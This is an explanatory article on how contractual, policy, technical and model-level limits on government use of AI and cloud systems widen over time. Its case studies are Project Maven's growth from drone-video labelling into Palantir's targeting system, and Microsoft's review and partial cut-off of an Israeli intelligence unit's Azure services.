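# How limits on the use of AI systems widen after the contract is signed

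## What a use limit is and how it can widen

A use limit is a restriction on what a customer may do with a product after buying it. Companies that sell artificial intelligence and cloud computing to governments often attach such limits. A ministry might buy a language model for translation or logistics and also agree that nobody will use it to aim weapons. Translation and logistics would then be permitted-use categories, which are kinds of work that the contract or the vendor's policy allows. Some government bodies have later used systems sold under such limits for surveillance, intelligence or choosing military targets. Use drift is the shift of a deployed system from the uses first agreed or announced to broader ones.

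The best-documented cases include Project Maven, a US military programme that began with drone video in 2017, an Israeli intelligence unit's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the deployment of Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, on US classified networks. Not every such case is a broken promise, because the vendor may have willingly signed a new agreement with the customer, or the narrow limit that people remember may never have been in the contract.

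### Who stands between the model and its use

The vendor makes the system and sells access to it. The customer is the government body that signs the contract and pays. The end user is the clerk, analyst or officer who types the request, and who may never have seen the contract. Military work often also involves an integrator, a company that builds the vendor's model into a larger product and supplies that product to the customer. Palantir, an American data-analysis firm, is the integrator in several US cases. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a command platform that US forces use in targeting, and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies run inside it. There can therefore be two contracts between a model's vendor and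 the officer who reads its output.

Each party sees only its own part of this chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the organisation at the end of the chain: a supplier may keep it as a commercial secret, a supplier may not notice that it has created the risk, or the risk may appear only when two suppliers' components are combined. The paper is about what users fail to learn from suppliers, but with use limits it is mostly the vendor that lacks information, because it cannot see how the system is used. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a small, concrete example. Any organisation in the chain can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, but each can see only the prompts it wrote. An integrator can therefore change a model's behaviour without the vendor's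 knowledge.

### Four places for a limit

The most obvious place to set a use limit is the contract. Vendors routinely restrict government use of their products, as the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), and how far they can go depends on how the government buys. When a US agency buys commercial software in the ordinary way, it starts from the vendor's standard terms and has to negotiate for any broader rights. An agency that orders through the government's central purchasing schedule gets the terms that the schedule's managers negotiated. An other transaction agreement, which the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) uses for prototypes, falls outside most procurement rules and contains whatever terms the two sides agree on. In 2025 the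 department signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It is harder to say what a vendor can do once a customer ignores a term.

An acceptable use policy is a vendor's list of forbidden or restricted uses. It becomes binding when the vendor writes it into its terms of service or licence (Klyman, 2024, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*). Klyman compared the policies of 30 AI developers as they stood in April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Only seven policies named surveillance, and only seven named weapons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now covers both in detail. Users may not build targeting or fire-control software with Claude or use it to track people for "battlefield management", and the rules also apply to end users of other companies' products built on Claude. But Anthropic reserves the right in the same policy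 to sign contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, so the public policy is a poor guide to what any one ministry has agreed to.

Technical gating restricts use by controlling who has an account, from which location, with which features and search filters, and on whose servers. A vendor that hosts the system can slow an account down or close it, and Anthropic lists both among its penalties. Anthropic also runs safeguards that block certain outputs as they appear, and lets vetted customers apply for looser ones. Gating can therefore stop a use while it is happening. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman argues that enforcement depends less on the contract's wording than on the technical controls the vendor can maintain once the model is inside a government network or another company's platform. Gating is weaker in those settings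 because a vendor that no longer hosts the system usually can't cut off access to it.

The last place a limit can sit is in the model itself, which can be trained to tend to decline certain requests, whatever the contract allows. Developers commonly do this by having people rate the model's answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. Klyman treats this as one way of building an acceptable use policy into the product. The model keeps this tendency when it is used in an integrator's platform, where the vendor's contract may not apply. A vendor can also train refusals differently for different buyers. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic told *TIME* its models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

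### The aid forms and the intercepted calls

A hypothetical case shows why a general-purpose system is hard to confine by any of these means. Suppose a defence ministry sends relief teams abroad after an earthquake and buys a translation service for the aid paperwork, such as claim forms, delivery notes and letters from village councils. A few months later, an intelligence unit in the same ministry starts using the service to translate transcripts of intercepted phone calls. The model, price and interface stay the same, and the vendor has not added a feature or shipped an update. The sentence "My brother will bring the documents on Thursday" could come from a letter about a claim or from a wiretap, and the correct translation is the same.

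A company that wants to keep a purpose-built machine out of intelligence work can sometimes leave out a part that such work needs. A translation model has no such part, because the same model can translate forms for relief teams and intercepted calls for an intelligence unit. A contract that permits "translation" covers both uses. Permitting only "translation of aid paperwork" excludes the calls, but the vendor will learn of a breach only if somebody can check what is being translated. Gating access to the model works better, provided that the relief teams have named accounts and the intelligence unit has none.

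Having the model refuse requests is the least effective way to enforce a use limit. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained why in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. They used the example of phishing emails, which lure people to a harmful link. The email itself is ordinary, and the harm is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To refuse phishing emails reliably, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions where the content is harmful whoever asks for it, such as sexual images of children, but translation is not one of them. Models that work as agents now have access to far more of a task than the chatbots of 2024 did, but the customer still decides what to show them.

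They are more hopeful about monitoring, since a person who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model judging a single request. One transcript from the invented ministry would prove little, but four thousand transcripts, all of two-sided phone conversations with time stamps, would be hard to mistake for claim forms. However, monitoring requires the vendor to be able to read the traffic, and an intelligence service has strong reasons to prevent that.

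### Six routes from narrow to broad

In the simplest case, a user breaks the limit. The contract covers only aid paperwork, but the intelligence unit uploads the calls anyway, even though it knows about the limit or should.

Customers can often get the same result by reading a vague term broadly. The ministry's lawyers might decide that translating calls about armed gangs on the road counts as "humanitarian support" because the calls help to protect the relief convoys. The customer makes that judgement first, and usually alone. The scope of a limit can depend on one word. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Department of Defense, as amended, prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman notes that this wording may not cover information about particular people that turns up as a by-product of a broader task.

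The ministry could also ask the vendor to add intelligence analysis to the contract. If the vendor agrees, the permitted uses widen by amendment. The vendor may charge a higher fee, and the amendment may never be made public.

Both parties must sign a contract amendment, but a vendor can change its acceptable use policy alone and at any time. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* presents this as one advantage of keeping the list of restricted uses in a separate document. Klyman records that in January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line that had forbidden "military and warfare" uses. If a customer's contract refers to whatever version of the vendor's policy is current, a deletion like that widens what the customer may do without changing the contract. Vendors also tighten their rules, as Anthropic did when it added a section against breaking into computers and networks. A vendor can also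 make exceptions without changing its public rules. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in late 2025, listed foreign intelligence analysis as a use the company might permit for selected government bodies, while its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance remained in force.

Limits also get lost when an integrator passes the system on. For example, the translation company might sell to a contractor that builds a "regional operations platform", and the ministry might then sign the contractor's terms, which never use the word "aid". Klyman found that cloud companies and other distributors have their own policies, which do not match those of the developers whose models they carry, and saw little evidence that distributors had built the means to enforce the developers' rules. Tillipman argues that when rights and restrictions are scattered across several layers of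 contract, the developer's own agreement with the government may not determine how people use the model in the field.

The remaining way a use limit can widen is through the data, with no change to the system. The translated claim forms hold the names, addresses and family ties of everyone who asked for help. If the intelligence unit later searches them for a suspect's relatives, the harm comes from the stored forms, even though every translation was within the limit. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) describes the same problem on a much larger scale. Personal data that companies collected for advertising and search ends up in the training data of commercial models, where it can serve surveillance and target lists. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models. Most of its examples of military use of such models were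 proposals and sales pitches, so it is stronger evidence that personal data could be used this way than that it has been.

### Function creep

Scholars of surveillance and data protection have an older name for much of this, function creep, which means the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. *How to Do It Right* (2022) cites EURODAC, the European Union's fingerprint database, as a famous example. Governments set it up to apply the Dublin convention's rules on which country must handle an asylum claim, and EU legislators later opened it to the police.

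European data-protection law has a rule against such changes, called purpose limitation. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that an organisation must define its purpose at the outset and may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Later processing must be compatible with those purposes or have its own legal basis. A limit of this kind can still widen if the law comes to permit more uses. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with a scheme for identifying AI agents in China, considers a power to trace people that begins with serious crime and spreads to administrative offences and civil disputes. It concludes that no technical protocol can prevent this, because the spread comes from additions to the list of legal grounds for tracing.

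*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) was the first paper on the concept itself, though hundreds of publications a year already used the term. In its definition, function creep changes what a data-processing system is supposed to do, and the change is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The change is imperceptible because each step looks like a little more of the same, and transformative because the steps add up to something different in kind. In the invented ministry, the relief teams might translate claim forms, then letters attached to the forms, then letters that soldiers found at a checkpoint, then calls. The change is contestable because one that large calls for a debate, and nobody held one because each step was small.

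In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that it is misleading to treat a new use of an algorithmic system as a deviation, because builders design these systems to be repurposed, and that anyone who complains of creep is relying on somebody's idea of the system's proper purpose. This objection is strong for language models, which have no natural purpose to depart from, but weaker where two parties have written down a purpose and signed it.

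### What counts as proof

Function creep is hard to prove when it happens in small steps, and a system may have had no settled purpose to begin with. A finding of use drift therefore needs a documented first limit, a documented later use, and evidence that connects the two. The first limit may be a contract clause, a dated version of a policy or, at the weakest, a public statement by the vendor or the customer about what the system was for. Documentation of the later use can come from court files, official records, a company's own admission or well-sourced reporting. The connecting evidence is needed because a large ministry holds many contracts. If it bought a model for paperwork and also translates intercepts, that does not show that it uses the model to translate them.

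A case that Kornweitz describes would fail at the second step. When the UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir to streamline its logistics, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The danger to them was real, but the programme said that Palantir had no access to its database of aid recipients, so the case shows no later use and therefore no drift.

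A case is a breach if the later use fell outside a limit in force at the time. It is a reinterpretation if the text stayed the same but the customer read it more broadly, and the wording left some room for that reading. It is a renegotiation if those entitled to change the limit did so before the new use began, whether both sides signed an amendment or the vendor rewrote its own policy.

The verdict is "never narrow" when the search for a first limit finds binding terms that already allowed the later use. *Digital identity architectures* (2023) makes a similar distinction for identity systems, where surveillance sometimes results from function creep and sometimes was intended from the beginning. The broad terms have to be on record, just as a narrow limit would, so a secret contract is not enough for this verdict.

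Resale by an integrator and a search of old data can each fall under any of these headings. If the vendor's terms required the integrator to pass the limit on and it didn't, the integrator breached those terms. If they didn't require this, the ministry at the end of the chain may have held broad rights from the start. The classification can also change during a contract. For example, an intelligence unit that uploads calls in March and gets an amendment allowing this in June is in breach only until the amendment.

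## Project Maven: from labelling drone video to choosing targets

In April 2017 the US military had more drone video than its analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up a small team called Project Maven to bring machine learning into military intelligence. The founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), made drone video the team's first task. The team was to supply computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images, for the campaign against the Islamic State group. Once the team succeeded with video, it was to put similar technology into "other defense intelligence mission areas", but Work wrote nothing about choosing targets or firing at them.

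Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team day to day, explained its aims at a conference that summer. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, he wanted the software to recognise 38 classes of object, and hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He said that AI would not be "selecting a target" in combat "any time soon". But he also said that people and computers together would improve "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which suggests that weapon systems might eventually use the labels.

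### What Google told its staff

Google quietly joined in September 2017. Its contract was with ECS Federal, a Virginia company that was the programme's integrator, rather than with the Department of Defense. After journalists revealed the work in March 2018, a Google spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only" (Fortune, 2018). Google added that the contract was only a test and covered non-classified images. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports that the company described it as a small deal to provide open-source software.

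Google expected its work on Maven to grow. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But in internal emails from September 2017, which appeared in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), the defence sales team put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending to reach $250 million a year. In the same exchange, Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, worried about what would happen if the press decided that Google was "secretly building AI weapons".

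The leak revealed less about how the military would use the software. According to an internal timeline, a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would work with the software. The core task was "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking" of objects, though the company was also considering "more challenging use-cases". The core task seems to fit the spokesperson's description, since Google was labelling video, but the customer decided how to use the labels. The Intercept (2018) reported that the department had asked bidders for technology to help drone analysts "better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State".

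### The protest and the 2018 principles

Many Google employees did not accept that labelling could be kept separate from strikes. In a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, they objected to helping with "military surveillance — and potentially lethal outcomes", as quoted in The Washington Times (2018). More than 3,000 had signed by April, and Firstpost later reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. Over 700 academics signed a separate letter. Greene told a staff meeting in April that she was sorry Google had taken the contract without ethical guidelines in place. She promised that the company would do no more such work until it had guidelines, according to Fortune (2018).

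On 1 June 2018 Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract. People who knew of the decision told The Intercept that Google would keep working until the contract expired in March 2019 and had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google would not pursue weapons or anything else made or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted by Data Center Dynamics. It also ruled out surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported that Pichai said in the same post that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

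Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, was sceptical of the pledge. Google's principles might not have ruled out Maven, since software that labels trucks in a video does not have injury as its principal purpose. Whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how much happens between the labelling and a missile strike.

### How Palantir built the Maven Smart System

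Cukor had wanted Google to go beyond labelling and build "a kind of Google Earth for war", a digital map on which an officer could click on a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who published a history of the programme in 2026, described this plan in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). When it became clear that Google would not build the map, Cukor took the idea to Palantir, whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data and not just display it, Manson said in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). It then spent about six months developing a pilot in competition with other companies, and that pilot became the Maven Smart System.

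The detection software took longer to become useful. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from military intelligence users, but Manson's later interviews were less favorable. In Somalia, one of the first places to receive the algorithms, the labels flickered on and off because the software processed each video frame separately. Analysts found this distracting and stopped using the software. Maven then sent someone who understood their work to sit with them and adjust the software, and it eventually picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

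Much of the later development took place in exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes one from the summer of 2020, three years after Work's memo on drone video. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that at least 21 software and AI companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, took part in the effort, and that ECS Federal brought firms in and dropped them as needs changed.

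The system had its first serious operational test when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American soldiers in Europe used it to look for Russian forces and passed what they found to the Ukrainians, sometimes within seconds of a Ukrainian strike. They called these finds "points of information", a term that Manson says they chose to stay just short of the legal definition of a target, but it did not keep them entirely out of trouble.

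### From a yellow box to a strike

The Washington think tank CSIS's explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Probasco's study together show how an object in an image becomes a nominated target. A computer-vision model searches satellite images or live drone video and draws a yellow box around anything that might be a target. An analyst checks the label, and can compare it with radar, intercepted signals and documents on the same map. Staff then pinpoint the object's location, filter out anything that is not a lawful target, and rank the rest.

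The software then lists the aircraft, artillery or other units that could carry out the strike and compares them by distance, fuel and time needed. A user picks one, and the request goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, the software collects images of the damage for analysts to assess.

Language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, came later. They let users ask questions about the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and suggest courses of action, but they do not find objects in images.

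People still take part, but at fewer points. Manson told Hendrix that the system's developers counted six places in the decision cycle where a human was involved. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of the six, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. The commander kept the final decision to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in a March 2026 post quoted by CSET: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

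The department's written policy is looser than Cooper's promise. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson reads as closer to supervision. A final decision may also mean less when software has done much of the work behind it. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

### Speed, accuracy and reach

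The most-quoted figures on speed come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven in 2022. According to Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, the official said US forces could hit fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after language models were added. Those figures describe capacity, while the number of targets American forces actually struck in the 2026 war with Iran was more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The strike counts do not show how many of those targets the software found or how many were already on a list.

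Probasco found that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target.

In test results from early 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven was less accurate outside deserts, which dominated its training data. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer error rate. Better image recognition would not prevent every mistake. A preliminary investigation blamed outdated intelligence for a strike on a school in Iran, though Vision of Humanity notes that any role for the Maven Smart System in the strike remains unconfirmed.

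Access to Maven has spread quickly. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the system had more than 20,000 users, and the department raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract above $1 billion. James Mazol, a senior defence official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO began using a version in the spring of 2025, and by October ten of its members wanted one for their own forces.

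In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the system a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A programme of record is a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. The department has asked for $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for Maven and a related battle-management network. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

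By then Maven had also spread into office work. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among its functions, and the department's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A use limit written in 2024 for a targeting tool would have had to cover these office uses too.

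### Google drops its pledges

Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles on 4 February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The new text commits the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The principles no longer list any kind of product that Google will refuse to build.

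Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the change in a blog post. Their first reason was that the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). *Google scraps promise not to develop AI weapons* quotes their reference to a "global competition" for leadership in AI. They also argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. These reasons support working with the military, but they do not explain why Google needed to give up a specific promise about weapons, since the 2018 principles already allowed other military work.

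The principles were Google's own policy, so Google could change them without anyone else's agreement. In 2026 it agreed to let the department use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

### Was "non-offensive" ever a contract term?

Nothing published shows that the contract barred offensive use. The claim that it did comes from a spokesperson and from executives defending the deal. The contract is not public. Under the only term described in the leaked emails, neither Google nor ECS Federal could issue a press release without the other's consent. If Google did have a clause on offensive use, the clause was with ECS Federal, and Google would have depended on the integrator to hold the military to it.

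Because the terms of Google's contract are secret, it is impossible to tell whether they were breached or were never narrow. The programme has nonetheless moved beyond the use Google announced. Google described a tool that flagged images for review, and the same programme now nominates targets and recommends weapons to hit them. This is evidence about the programme, not about Google's own code, which the later system may not have used.

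People inside the programme dispute that its purpose drifted. Manson reports that Cukor and his backers wanted to target people and objects with AI "from the outset". In an interview carried by TechYes, she recounts asking one insider whether Maven was meant to support offensive strikes. He answered, "yeah, of course, it’s not like we’re doing it for kicks". These people saw the project succeed and may want credit for having planned it, but older evidence supports their recollections. Probasco notes that Cukor had written two draft concepts on connecting intelligence with operations before he joined the Pentagon, and his remark about weapon systems dates from 2017.

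Against this, Work's memo covers only intelligence, and the public was told at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. If the insiders are right, the plan was broader than those statements, and the military later did what it had always meant to do. The term "non-offensive" was loose enough to fit either account. Manson grants that it has a literal sense, because analysing video is intelligence work and some of the operators hoped to reduce civilian harm. A clause that used the word without defining it would have let the military argue that labelling is never offensive, whatever it leads to.

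### What Google's withdrawal changed

When Google left, Maven lost a supplier that Cukor had considered the best company in the world, but the work continued. Google kept its contract until it expired, other large technology firms stayed in, and Palantir had a pilot of the map after about six months. Manson says the AI was "extremely shonky" for years afterwards, so immature technology probably slowed the programme more than Google's departure did.

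The effects on Google lasted longer. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company stayed wary of defence work for several years, then returned to it with less room for dissent. A former employee who resigned over Maven told her that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the dispute, which made it harder for staff to organise. When Google negotiated its classified agreement in 2026, about 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the number later reached around a thousand, but management went ahead with the agreement.

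After Google withdrew, the military went from a supplier whose staff objected to the work to one whose leaders were eager for it, Palantir. The department has since become dependent on Palantir. Jon Bateman, who worked at the Pentagon in Maven's early years, suggested in his interview with Manson that a vendor too central to replace may prove a more lasting problem for the department than a vendor with scruples. Google had no say in these developments after it left. Palantir built the map that Cukor had first wanted from Google, and officers now use it to choose targets.

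## Microsoft Azure and Israel's Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's access to its Azure cloud. It could do this because the military was renting storage and computing on Microsoft's own servers, which gave the company more power over its customer than Google had after leaving Project Maven. It was much harder for Microsoft to find out what the military was doing with those services, and four months earlier the company had announced that it had found nothing wrong.

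### What Microsoft sells to Israel

In a public statement in May, Microsoft (2025) said it sells software, professional services, and Azure cloud and AI services, including language translation, to Israel's defence ministry, and helps defend Israel's networks against foreign attack. The company calls this a standard commercial relationship, so the ministry must follow the same terms of service, acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct as any other customer.

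Microsoft went beyond its normal contracts in one case. For some weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages, it gave the Israeli government emergency help in rescuing the hostages. Microsoft says it approved some requests and refused others, but it has not said which.

The May statement said the terms required human oversight and access controls, and forbade customers to harm people or organisations. It did not say that they prohibited mass surveillance. In August 2025, after journalists reported that the Israeli military was storing intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft added that its standard terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had insisted on this principle for more than two decades.

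### The Associated Press figures

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, February 2025) gives figures from internal company data reviewed by the Associated Press. In March 2024 the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI systems was nearly 200 times as high as just before the October 2023 attack. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) by July 2024. Its use of Microsoft's computing power rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. The article gives no starting level for AI use, so the 200-fold rise may have begun from very little.

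The same data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools, but not what the military was translating. For that, the reporters relied on an unnamed Israeli intelligence officer. He said that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. He could search the text for, say, people giving each other directions, and then use the military's own AI systems to pinpoint the place. In his account, Azure produced text that the military's targeting systems could draw on, but did not pick targets itself.

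One intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The military says that an Arabic speaker should check the translations, and that analysts and senior officers examine each target independently.

### The stored phone calls

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, whose role is similar to that of the US National Security Agency. The reporters used leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 unnamed sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

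The documents, which are the firmer evidence, suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters converted this to about 200 million hours of audio, which is not a count of actual recordings. Dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, and the reporters could not tell how much of the data was Unit 8200's. The Guardian also reported that the unit had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top-secret material. In 2023 Microsoft estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

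Most of the information about what the unit stored, and why, comes from the unnamed sources. They said the unit had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. With Azure it began keeping the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, and several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, though no published document supports this. They also said the calls often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wants to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the stored calls are "where they find the excuse". Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

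The reporters traced the project to a meeting in late 2021 at Microsoft's headquarters, where Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, won the support of the chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate, customised area within Azure. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that Nadella had attended for only ten minutes, that the meeting was about protecting Israel from cyberattacks, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians on its services. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial seems to conflict with Microsoft's own list of what it sells to the ministry.

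### The first review and the second

In May 2025, Microsoft announced its first review of whether anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. They found "no evidence to date" of such use, and no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that the company did not name the outside firm or release its report. Microsoft also did not answer their question about whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

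In May, Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or what happens in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. Neither limit applies to the stored calls, which the reporters said were in Microsoft's own data centres. The company could switch those off, but it had promised not to read their contents.

The second review began on 15 August, nine days after the newspaper story, and tested a more specific allegation, that a military unit was using Azure to store calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which worked with a technical consultancy. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that nobody opened the ministry's content. The investigators studied Microsoft's own business records, which Smith said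 included financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

Those records were enough to support "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Covington finished its work after Smith's September announcement, and its factual findings did not change.

A customer's bill shows how many terabytes an account holds, in which country, and which AI tools it runs. An email may show what an engineer believed the files to be. But neither can show whose voices are in a recording, or what an officer did after listening to it. Microsoft has published nothing from the second review that confirms or rules out the use of the calls in planning airstrikes.

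The first review had also drawn on company documents and staff interviews, so at least some of the evidence that Covington found was probably available in May. But the second team knew where to look, because The Guardian had raised what Microsoft in August called "additional and precise allegations". An investigator looking for a large store of audio in the Netherlands can start with the storage bills, but has no obvious place to start when asked whether Azure has harmed anybody.

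### What Microsoft switched off

On 25 September 2025 Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit, which the press identified as Unit 8200. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that the unit had lost access to large-scale data processing, including AI-powered analysis. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. The company has not said what the ministry replied.

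The unit had seven weeks' notice before Microsoft cut off its access. *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* (Ynet) reports, citing The Guardian, that the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes of the surveillance material and that the military hastily moved it after the August story. Sources named Amazon's cloud as the possible destination, but neither Amazon nor the military commented. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, cites unnamed military officials who told Israeli outlets that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data first. Microsoft's summary says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to transfer the data to a competitor.

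If these accounts are right, the unit kept its recordings but lost the tools Microsoft had supplied for working with them. The officials said the move had not harmed the military's operations, but they had an obvious reason to say so. Israel Hayom expected the change of provider to take time because the military had relied on Azure for real-time processing and pattern recognition as well as storage.

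The Israeli military could also have moved the surveillance to another Azure subscription. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, which carried an Associated Press report, the military controlled hundreds of others, and Microsoft would not say how it would prevent such a move.

Most of the business continued. Microsoft's final summary lists the same products as the May 2025 statement: software, professional services, Azure cloud services, and Azure AI services including translation. The cybersecurity work also continues. Microsoft therefore still sells the ministry the kinds of service it withdrew from one unit, and relies on the same terms to limit how the other units use them.

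### Whether the unit broke the terms

Microsoft has never published a finding that Unit 8200 broke its contract. Smith wrote that the evidence supported parts of the newspaper story and that the company was taking steps "to ensure compliance with our terms of service". But The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, citing The Guardian, reported that Microsoft had privately told Israeli officials that the unit had "violated the company's terms of service" by storing the surveillance data. Microsoft's actions fit the reported private statement better, since it switched the services off and put the burden on the ministry to justify them.

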